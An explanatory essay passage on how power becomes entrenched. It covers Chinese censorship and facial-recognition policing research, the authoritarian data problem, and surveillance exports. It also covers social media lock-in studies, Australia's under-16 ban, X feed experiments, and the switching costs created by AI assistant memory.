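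The silence about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown depends on continuing work. Platforms update their lists of forbidden words, police visit the same victims' families every June, and contractors train new censors. This work mostly controls attention, and much of its effect would probably fade if it stopped. Some of the loss is already permanent, because witnesses have died without telling anyone what they saw and nobody was able to count the dead. Recovering the rest depends on copies that the Communist Party cannot reach. Some of those were in Hong Kong, where public libraries have removed books about 1989 since the national security law took effect.

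## China: facial recognition and the policing of protest

Censorship can keep people from learning that others are angry, but once a crowd has gathered, the government needs the police. Over the past decade Chinese police departments have bought large amounts of facial recognition software, which compares faces on camera with photographs on file. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these purchases reduce unrest and whether they help suppliers develop new products. If they do both, each protest could leave the government better equipped to prevent the next one.

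### What police bought after unrest

The study starts from 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news outlets reported in China between 2014 and 2020. Beraja and colleagues then searched 2,997,105 government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition firms. Of these firms, 1,095 had won at least one contract from the police or another security agency. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

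The main analysis compares unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with the number of security contracts the prefecture signed in the next three months. It controls for lasting differences between prefectures and for anything that affected the whole country in a given quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.7 contracts. The average prefecture had 2.4 events and signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Police also bought more cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition software, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

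A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software, so growth could explain the link between them. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used differences in unrest that were predicted by the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm may keep people at home in one city while those in a drier city go out. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. The estimated effect of this predicted unrest on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate would be biased if storms led police to buy software for some other reason, such as disaster relief, but weather on its own did not predict purchases.

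### Whether the software reduced unrest

Restless places buy more software, so simply comparing prefectures that have much of it with those that have little would make it look useless or harmful. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that favours protest leads to less unrest where police already have more software:

unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × (weather × software already bought) + other terms

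They estimated *a* at 0.92 and *b* at −0.23. If a change in the weather would raise unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of software, it would raise unrest by only 0.69 in a prefecture with one standard deviation more software. The extra software removed about a quarter of the effect. Software that banks, hospitals and schools bought made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect modern or well-run local government.

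This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. In the basic version, *b* is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it is significant at the 5% level when the calculation allows for population. Cameras alone had no clear effect. Cameras and software together cut the effect of the weather by more than half, but prefectures with more of both had more unrest in average weather. The estimates show a net reduction only when conditions favoured protest more than usual.

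### What the contracts did for the suppliers

Firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture with above-median recent unrest registered about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Before the contract, their output had not been growing unusually fast. Police contracts can give firms money and access to government data, both of which they can use to develop products for other customers.

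The firms were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that got their first contract from another public body in a place with similar unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the contracts hurt firms without them. But they measured innovation mainly by counting software releases, most of which they regard as small inventions.

### Whether the loop could continue without limit

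Beraja and colleagues infer that unrest leads police to buy facial recognition software, that the orders help firms improve it, and that better software then reduces unrest. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They say the cycle is not inevitable, since a government that might seize successful companies discourages innovation.

The loop also tends to slow itself down, because software that works reduces unrest and gives police less reason to buy more. To see how much this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that unrest starts at 100 and creates a 2% yearly risk that the regime will fall, and that the risk shrinks in proportion to unrest. Each unit of software cuts unrest by a quarter. The government buys either one unit a year for every 100 points of unrest, or one unit every year regardless of unrest.

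| Purchases | Effect of old software | Unrest | Regimes that fall to revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow unrest | Fades by a tenth each year | Settles at about 36 | Half within about 90 years |
| Follow unrest | Never fades | About 3 after a century, still falling slowly | All eventually, but half last over 70,000 years |
| One unit every year | Never fades | Falls by a quarter every year | About 8% |

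Permanence requires the yearly risks to add up to a finite total, and they do so only in the last row. That row requires police to keep buying when there is no unrest, and each purchase to cut unrest by the same proportion as the one before. The first condition is plausible, because officials who fear unrest may buy software before any occurs, and shops and foreign governments also pay suppliers to improve their products. The second is much less plausible, because protesters learn to avoid a system once they know how it works, and seven years of data is too short a record to tell whether its effect lasts for generations. Even if both conditions held, the regime could still fall to a war, a coup or a disputed succession.

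### How repression spoils the ruler's data

Repression may also make the software less accurate, because it learns from the same kind of guarded speech that hampered the Stasi. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Yang tested the idea on censorship by running 10 million Weibo posts through a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive material (Farrell, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, 2023). According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Training on additional censored posts hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, where people could speak more freely,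 improved accuracy significantly.

Censors can therefore benefit from free speech abroad, as Yang and Roberts (2023) also argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. The benefit is limited because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on foreign platforms, as the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) notes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*. A single world government would have no foreign platforms from which to collect franker speech.

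The problem could be worst in a crisis. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Margaret Roberts explains that people may suddenly say things they had kept to themselves for years, and the model will have been trained on few examples of such statements.

Predicting who will protest is difficult for another reason, which Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, emphasise. Very few people are active dissidents, so even an accurate system mostly flags innocent people. If *p* is the share of dissidents in the population, *s* the share of them that the system catches and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, then:

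share of flagged people who are dissidents = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a dissident, and the system correctly classifies 99% of dissidents and 99% of everyone else. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 dissidents and wrongly flag 9,999 other people, so only about 1% of those flagged would be dissidents. Raising the threshold for flagging someone would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged but miss more dissidents.

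A better system could have a smaller *f*, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If a system wrongly flagged one person in 100,000, about 91% of those flagged would be dissidents. It is harder to say whether a system trained on frightened people could ever become that accurate. But even the cruder system would let police concentrate on 10,000 people instead of a million, and Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that Chinese officials accept many false alarms to avoid missing anyone.

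### Data that are harder to fake

The problem is most serious for software meant to infer people's opinions. Facial recognition is less affected because it only has to learn what people look like, which fear does not change. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known people in controlled settings but doubt that it can pick out unknown opponents. A defender of the loop could reply that police should rely less on what people say and more on where they go, whom they meet and how their bodies react.

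According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. It cites Xinjiang, in China's far west, where the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and risk scores to monitor the Uyghur minority. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) suggests that the extra data from surveillance could outweigh the harm that repression does to Chinese AI research, but this is a hypothesis about innovation and doesn't show that police can predict dissent.

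People can falsify behaviour too, by leaving their phones at home or covering their faces. Pan saw many women in China wearing sun masks that showed only their eyes and mouths, probably to protect their skin. Bodily signals are harder to control but harder to interpret. A fast pulse during a leader's speech could mean anger, fear or caffeine. To learn which signals indicate disloyalty, software needs examples of people already known to be loyal or disloyal, but frightened people hide their true loyalties. A device that could read thoughts might avoid this problem.

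### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where many residents had spent more than three months under pandemic restrictions. Many Chinese people believed that barriers had delayed the rescue, which officials denied. Videos of the fire spread faster than censors could delete them. On 26 November people gathered to mourn on a Shanghai street named after Urumqi, and students in Nanjing held up blank sheets of paper. Protests soon followed in Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities, and on dozens of campuses. People sent videos through VPNs to Li Ying, a Chinese artist in Italy, who published them on Twitter.

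The protesters needed little organisation because people all over China had the same complaint. Pan thinks most people tolerate surveillance while its mistakes harm only a few, and that the lockdowns provoked a backlash because they disrupted so many lives. Officials could also abuse the automated pandemic controls. Every resident had a "health code" on their phone, and a red one barred them from travelling. In June 2022 officials in Henan province turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, apparently to stop them from protesting about their frozen savings.

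Surveillance failed to prevent the November protests but helped police find people afterwards. Participants told foreign reporters that officers had phoned them because their mobiles had been near a demonstration. One man had worn a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket on the way, but police still traced his phone. Officers also stopped people in the street and searched their phones for VPNs and foreign apps. In this case location data was harder to fake than a face, but it showed only where someone had been, so police still had to ask why they were there.

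On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. The protests probably hastened the decision, but they cannot have been its only cause. The government had already begun to loosen the rules on 11 November, infections had reached a record, and the controls were straining local budgets and hurting the economy. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a pattern in which the authorities tighten control until it provokes a backlash and then abruptly relax it. They note that the authorities kept detaining protesters and suppressing discussion of the protests while lifting the pandemic rules.

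These events are consistent with *AI-tocracy*, which found that software reduces unrest but does not prevent it. The study could not measure the effect of software on a nationwide wave of anger, because it compares prefectures within the same quarter, which removes anything that affects the whole country equally. Such a wave is more dangerous to the regime than local unrest, because in Kuran's model each crowd encourages the next. The streets emptied within days, but police pressure and the end of the lockdowns came so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

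### Language models in censorship and policing

Chinese platforms now use AI to scan posts and private messages, and human censors then judge the difficult cases. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about immortality. The message appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone, and his colleague never received it. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) analyse an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese company developed and sold. Their study is also titled *AI-tocracy*, but it is separate from the one on facial recognition.

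Older censorship software looks mainly for listed words, but a language model can also recognise a complaint that contains none of them. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model meant to flag sensitive material, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. Nobody has established who built the system or how well it worked.

Evidence about policing is more limited. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked for help with surveillance proposals. One proposal described a tool that would use travel and police records to give warnings about Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. This shows that some officials or contractors wanted such a tool, but not that any police force used one.

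Censorship can make a language model less useful to the censors. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek sometimes refused or made mistakes when she used it to analyse Chinese legal documents. The savings from AI are also uncertain, because people still have to review difficult cases. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion, and says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the cost.

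### Exports of surveillance technology

Exports could keep the loop going even without protests in China, because foreign customers would continue to pay for improvements. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by the firms they studied. In 2025 the research group InterSecLab analysed leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that had supplied censorship and surveillance systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Law says the documents describe AI that scores network users' behaviour and marks some users as suspicious, leaving human analysts to decide what to do. NED, an American foundation that supports democracy movements, says low prices and China's influence over technical standards make such products attractive to authoritarian governments.

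The buyers risk becoming dependent on their supplier. Pan points out that if Beijing restricted its models to domestic use, foreign governments that relied on them would lose access, and American companies could cut off their customers in the same way. East Germany's rulers were similarly vulnerable because their survival depended on decisions in Moscow. The risk is smaller for models that a government has already downloaded, because the developer cannot take them back.

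Buying the equipment does not guarantee control either. Iran, which has bought surveillance technology from Chinese firms, installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its head-covering rules, but many women kept defying the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

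## Social media: why users stay on platforms they would rather not have

Many people keep using social media platforms that they wish nobody used. Deleting an account takes a few minutes, and the company cannot punish anyone for leaving, whereas Chinese police can question people who evade the state's controls. But someone who leaves alone loses touch with people who stay, so how much a person loses by leaving depends on what other people do.

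### How an early lead can decide a market

A service has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Path dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of a railway track gauge, which is more useful to each railway when more of its connecting lines use it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that chance events in such markets can lock everyone into a technology that may not be the best.

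Suppose two social networks, A and B, open on the same day. Half of all people prefer A and half prefer B, and using the preferred one is worth 2.5 points to them. Everyone also gains one point for each person already on the network they join. People arrive one at a time in random order and never switch. If A leads by two users, someone who prefers B still joins B, because 2.5 is more than 2. Once A leads by three, even people who prefer B join A, so its lead keeps growing and everyone who arrives later joins it too.

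On average, the market settles on one network after nine people arrive. Each network starts with an even chance of winning, but the first person to arrive raises her favourite's chance to two in three. If the second person has the same taste, that chance rises to five in six.

The timing of any intervention matters. If the government gave one point from the start to everyone who joined B, B's chance of winning would rise from one half to two thirds. Once A has 100 users and B has 3, even a subsidy of 50 points would attract nobody, because a person who prefers B would get 55.5 points from B and 100 from A. Arthur likewise concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo this kind of lock-in. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he wrote that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict the winner.

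The example leaves out that people can use two networks at once, and that they care more about where their friends are than about the total number of users. It also leaves out people who don't want to join either network.

### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Most economic models of networks assume that a service affects only the people who use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In 2023, they asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Their main samples contained 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, as well as students who used only one of the two or neither.

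| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and everyone else stays | Wants to be paid $55 | Wants to be paid $47 |
| She leaves after all other participants at her university have been offered money to leave | Wants to be paid $39 | Wants to be paid $37 |
| All participants at her university leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

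Students who did not use the platforms would pay even more for everyone to leave, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. Among users, 60% would pay something to remove TikTok from their campus and 46% would pay to remove Instagram. The average value users placed on Instagram is negative because a large minority strongly want it gone, while the median user valued having it on campus at about $10.

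People often answer questions about imaginary money carelessly, so Bursztyn and colleagues tied the answers to real offers. They told students that one student at each university would be chosen at random and that a computer would draw the amount to offer her. If the offer was higher than the minimum she had said she would accept, she would get the money and have to deactivate her account. If it was lower, nothing would happen. This rule gives students a reason to answer honestly. A student who would really leave for $50 but asks for $80 misses out if the computer draws $60. If she asks for $30 and the computer draws $40, she has to leave for less than her real minimum. The researchers said they would visit the profiles of those who left and ask for screenshots of their app use.

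A student counted as willing to pay $40 for everyone to leave TikTok if they preferred a campus without the app to keeping it and receiving $40. One student would be chosen to decide for everyone, and if that student went back to the app early, Bursztyn and colleagues would end the deactivation for all. They promised to go ahead only at universities where they had recruited two thirds of the students. They never reached that share, so no mass deactivation took place. Students in the Instagram survey had estimated, on average, a 45% chance that one would. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may come close to deception.

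The sample also limits what the prices show. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. When asked directly, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. The participants were mostly women, and they answered during the summer holidays, when social media may matter more because friends are apart.

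Some users want a temporary break from an app without wanting it gone permanently. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of TikTok users would pay to remove it from their campus for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Users placed a high value on map apps even when everyone would lose them together, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the results. Among users who would prefer a world without their platform, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

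### Why leaving one at a time fails

Based on the average figures for TikTok, if a typical user values a campus without TikTok at $0, she values using it along with everyone else at −$24. She would need $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without it must be worth −$24 − $55 = −$79 to her, which is fairly close to the −$65 that non-users reported. If everyone else left, staying would be worth $39 more to her than leaving with them.

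| | Everyone else stays | Everyone else leaves |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −$24 | $39 |
| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, she is better off staying. But if everyone stays for that reason, they each end up at −$24, when they could all have had zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table is only a rough guide, because it treats very different students as one person and assumes that everyone who is offered money to leave accepts it.

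The students' answers suggest that a voluntary exodus from TikTok would stop much sooner than a revolt in Kuran's model, in which each new protester makes it easier for the next to join. About 8% of users would leave without payment while everyone else stayed, and about 28% would do so once everyone else had been asked to leave. If people decide for themselves and leaving becomes easier as others go, at most about 28% will ever leave, although more than twice as many would pay for everyone to go.

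Companies also have a reason to make life worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues point to the green bubbles in which iPhones display messages from Android phones. The colour shows who lacks an iPhone, and the embarrassment may lead some of those people to buy one. A company that profits from the discomfort of non-users will not organise a joint exit, so somebody else has to enforce one.

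### Australia's attempt at a joint exit

Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online* notes that the law penalises companies but not children or their parents. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

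The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, is following a group of children for two years. It published its first results in July 2026.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Just before the ban | About three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Have an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Use a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that the later figures come from 803 children, so chance could move them by about three percentage points either way. The drop in accounts is too large to be due to chance, but the drop in use is less certain.

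The platforms bear most of the blame. Just over half of the children who still had accounts said nobody had asked them to prove their age, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. Social Media Today's *70% of teens in Australia still access social media despite bans* reports that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but many children had more than one account or could open another. The regulator is investigating five platforms. Courts are due to hear legal challenges to the ban in November 2026.

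The ban has changed little else so far. The Greek news site Enikos reports that children spent about as much time as before on sport, music, and seeing friends and family, and that more than 65% said the ban had not affected their lives. They did make more use of messaging apps, many of which the law exempts.

We can learn little from these results about whether children would be happier if they all left together, because they haven't done so. A child who obeys the law while four in five of her classmates stay on the platforms is close to the bottom left of the table above, where users lose the most by leaving. The survey does show that a joint exit is much easier to announce than to bring about. Stronger enforcement would also reduce political freedom. To find out who is under 16, a platform has to check adults too, and people who must identify themselves to open an account will find it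 harder to criticise a government anonymously.

### What X's feed changed and did not change back

People who cannot easily leave a platform will spend years seeing whatever it shows them. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The default algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and put the posts it predicted would interest them near the top.

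Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid active American users to spend about seven weeks that summer on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and off for people who had. This table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on their old feed.

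| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right column are. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction across all the questions on policy and current events combined. That is enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm on did not change which party people identified with or how much they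 disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people chose to follow. The algorithm showed users about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, 27% more posts from political activists, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who saw more posts from conservative activists started to follow some of them. Switching off the algorithm does not change which accounts a user follows, so those activists' posts appeared in the chronological feed as well. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, people who had been moved to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not.

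This looks like hysteresis, but the researchers compared newcomers to the algorithm with long-time users rather than switching it on and then off again for the same people. The two groups differed in other ways too. For example, those on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control what one sees, could still explain part of it.

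Chance is a less likely explanation. The reported results imply that switching the algorithm off could have moved opinion back by at most about 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter of the shift from switching it on. They do not show whether opinions would return after a year. Users can also reverse the cause themselves by unfollowing accounts, so this is a much milder form of hysteresis than the burning of an archive.

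Other effects of feeds fade quickly. In an experiment on X reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), people who saw fewer hostile political posts felt less angry and sad, and those who saw more felt worse. Neither difference was detectable after the experiment ended. Because mood depends on what someone has just read, it changes more easily than the list of accounts they follow, which stays the same until they edit it.

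The study's seven weeks in one summer may also be a poor guide to the algorithm's usual effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated how users would have behaved under different feeds, and found that a chronological feed would have increased their engagement in about a third of months.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

The results from X seem to conflict with those of a much larger project. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta moved tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Related experiments on Facebook that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded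 sources also left attitudes largely unchanged.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that the Meta researchers could only switch the algorithm off, because almost everyone was already using it. Switching off X's algorithm also had no effect on opinions. We would expect the Meta results if the feed had influenced people years before and the influence had lasted, but we would expect them equally if it had never influenced anyone. Nobody has published a comparable test that switches Meta's algorithm on for people who have not used it. Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the algorithmic feed used for comparison was not its usual one.

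Experiments in which people stop using a platform partly test whether the accounts they follow account for much of its influence, since leaving cuts them off from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving Facebook before the 2020 election reduced participants' support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. These findings fit the idea that followed accounts matter, but people who leave a platform also lose everything else on it.

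None of these experiments can measure how feeds change society as a whole. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that an algorithm may change what people write by rewarding some posts with more readers. A participant assigned to a chronological feed still reads posts by politicians and journalists who have learned to write for the algorithm. If this affected the whole country, both groups in an experiment would show the effect, and comparing them would not reveal it.

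### Who controls the feed

In *The Ground of First Struggle* (2018), the philosopher and former Google strategist James Williams writes that "a few dozen people" can shape the attention of billions. He thinks people must change the systems that direct their attention before any political reform worth having is possible. The experiments support the more modest claim that whoever runs a feed can move some opinions slightly. With hundreds of millions of users, that could matter in a close election. But seven weeks on X's feed did not change party loyalty, which is harder to shift and matters more for who governs.

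Elon Musk may not have chosen the direction of the effect. He had owned X for less than a year when the experiment ran, and did not endorse Trump until July 2024. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) found, in an experiment with a control group of nearly two million daily users, that the algorithm already favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries. An algorithm that promotes whatever keeps people reading can help one side without anyone intending it to. Still, an owner who dislikes the result can change it, and users would find it hard to tell.

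TikTok shows how such control can change hands. In April 2024 the US Congress required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or have the app banned, partly because lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use the app to influence Americans. President Trump repeatedly postponed the ban while his administration arranged a sale. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the American business. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each hold 15% of it, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The joint venture is responsible for retraining the recommendation system on American users' data and for deciding which videos to remove. Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is a political ally of Trump, stores the data and oversees the system's security.

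Within days, some users complained that the app was hiding videos critical of the government's immigration raids. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Outsiders could not easily check either account, and there is no good evidence so far that the new owners have changed the political balance of what people see. Some users deleted the app in protest, but most stayed. One would expect this from the students' answers, since people are reluctant to leave a large network on their own, even when it has a new owner.

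The sale is evidence against platform owners being entrenched, because a state forced one of the world's most successful technology companies to give up control of its most valuable foreign market. It also shows how a platform could help to entrench a government. A ruling party that can decide who owns the main platforms can approve owners who share its views, so it does not need a censorship office. It would still have to win elections against opponents who can use other platforms, newspapers and television, so its position would be much weaker than that of China's Communist Party.

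### Platforms that lost their users

Myspace was the most popular social network in the world until Facebook overtook it in 2008. *Increasing Returns*, the Santa Fe Institute's summary of Arthur's ideas, uses Facebook's victory as an example of how a company that gets ahead can lock in a market, but Myspace's earlier lead did not lock in the market. News Corporation bought Myspace in 2005 as part of a $580 million deal and sold it six years later for about $35 million. Friendster had lost its early lead to Myspace, and most American teenagers have since stopped using Facebook.

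Two features missing from the numerical example help explain these defeats. People can join a new network without leaving the old one, so nobody has to be the first to leave. A small network can also be very useful if it includes the people a user wants to reach. Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and spread from one university to another, so a student who joined found her classmates there even though Myspace had far more users. She could also rebuild her profile in an evening, which would be harder with a service that held years of her personal memories, as some AI assistants now do.

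Large companies have learned from this history. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees. The US government later sued to undo the purchase, but in November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had not proved Meta held a monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube now compete with Meta. Buying one rival did not prevent another from growing to a similar size. If half of leading platforms lost their lead within ten years, the yearly hazard would be about 7%, far above the 2% used earlier for an ordinary regime.

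That is a strong objection to the idea that any one company's power is permanent. It is weaker against the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, because most people who left Myspace went to another platform, where they had the same reasons to stay. Platform owners have also kept control over how to rank what users see, even as one leading platform replaced another. Governments have begun to limit that control. Since 2023 the European Union has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. If the findings from X hold elsewhere, this option will most help people who choose it before they have ever used the algorithmic feed. Few people do, because the algorithmic feed is usually the default.

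## AI assistants that remember their users

An AI assistant that someone has used for years may have a record of her medical worries, the tone she likes in letters and the names of her children's teachers, including things she no longer remembers telling it. If this record makes the assistant more useful and she can't move it to another assistant, she has a reason to stay even if all her friends use a different one.

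### How an assistant stores and finds facts

The language model that writes an assistant's replies does not normally change while someone is using it. The assistant's memory of a user is text that the company stores separately and adds to the model's input. If a user asks for a dinner recipe, the model may receive her question together with a note that she is vegetarian.

Assistants commonly combine two methods. One keeps a short summary of the user's job, family and preferences, and adds it to every conversation. The other searches old conversations for passages related to the new question. Software turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It then compares the question's vector *q* with each stored vector *m*:

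similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If a question about dinner is (3, 1), a note about being vegetarian is (4, 2) and a note about a tax return is (−1, 3), the notes' similarities to the question are 0.99 and 0. The software gives the model the first note and leaves out the second. A fact that the search misses has no effect on the reply, although the company still holds it.

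Users can now move some of this record between companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, provides a prompt that users paste into their old assistant, asking it to list what it has stored about them. They then paste the reply into Claude's memory settings, which takes under a minute according to Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over*. Google's *Make the switch* announced a similar tool for its assistant, Gemini, in March 2026. The imported summary may include a user's writing style and relatives' names, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini now lets you import your chats and data*.

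Gemini also accepts a user's old chats, but Android Authority notes that it doesn't connect directly to other services, so people have to export the files and upload them by hand. An export from ChatGPT can take up to seven days to arrive, according to TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude*.

A summary leaves out most of a long history. Someone with 2,000 conversations of 1,000 words each has a history of two million words, and a 1,000-word summary is 0.05% of that. The old assistant also writes the summary, so the user may not notice what is missing.

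### Brcic's argument about the cost of leaving

In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) argues that an assistant's memory of its user is the most powerful form of lock-in that technology companies have yet created. Social networks become more valuable as more people join, but he thinks an assistant becomes more valuable to each user as it learns more about her, an effect he calls "Network Effect 2.0". A user who left would lose an assistant that anticipates what she wants, and might feel that she had lost part of herself.

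Brcic suggests that the value of memory could grow exponentially, following Reed's law, because an assistant can draw insights from any combination of facts. Among *n* facts there are 2^*n* − *n* − 1 groups of two or more, so ten facts form 1,013 groups and a hundred form more than 10^30. If each group were worth a billionth of a cent, a chat history containing a hundred facts would be worth more than all the wealth in the world. Nearly all combinations must therefore be worthless, so we can learn little about how value grows by counting them.

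Brcic asserts the growth law without measuring it, and says researchers still need to do so. He proposes four measures of how hard it is to switch assistants: lost productivity, the time a new assistant takes to become as useful as the old one, emotional attachment, and whether users with memory turned on are more likely to stay.

The way an assistant's benefit grows with use determines whether a user's loss from switching has a limit. Suppose that only so much information about a person helps with her requests, and that each month of use adds a fifth of the benefit still missing. After a year, the assistant provides 93% of the full benefit. A long-standing user who starts again elsewhere loses the whole benefit in the first month, 80% of it in the second, and so on. Her total loss is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 months' worth of the full benefit, whether she had used the old assistant for five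 years or fifty. If she could import 80% of what was useful, she would lose only one month's worth. But if the benefit grew by the same amount every month, the new assistant would never catch up with the old one, and her total loss would keep growing without limit.

For everyday requests, the benefit of remembering more about a user seems more likely to level off. A note that someone is vegetarian helps with every recipe, but a record of what they cooked three years ago seldom does, and many facts go out of date. Brcic's argument fits better for people who use an assistant as a diary or confidant, because they value the history itself.

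Companies behave as though an assistant's memory discourages users from switching to another. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* says that starting over can feel "daunting", and Google would have had little reason to build an import tool if nobody hesitated to switch. This is evidence that memory discourages some users from switching, but not that the effect is large or growing.

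### What people can still do without AI

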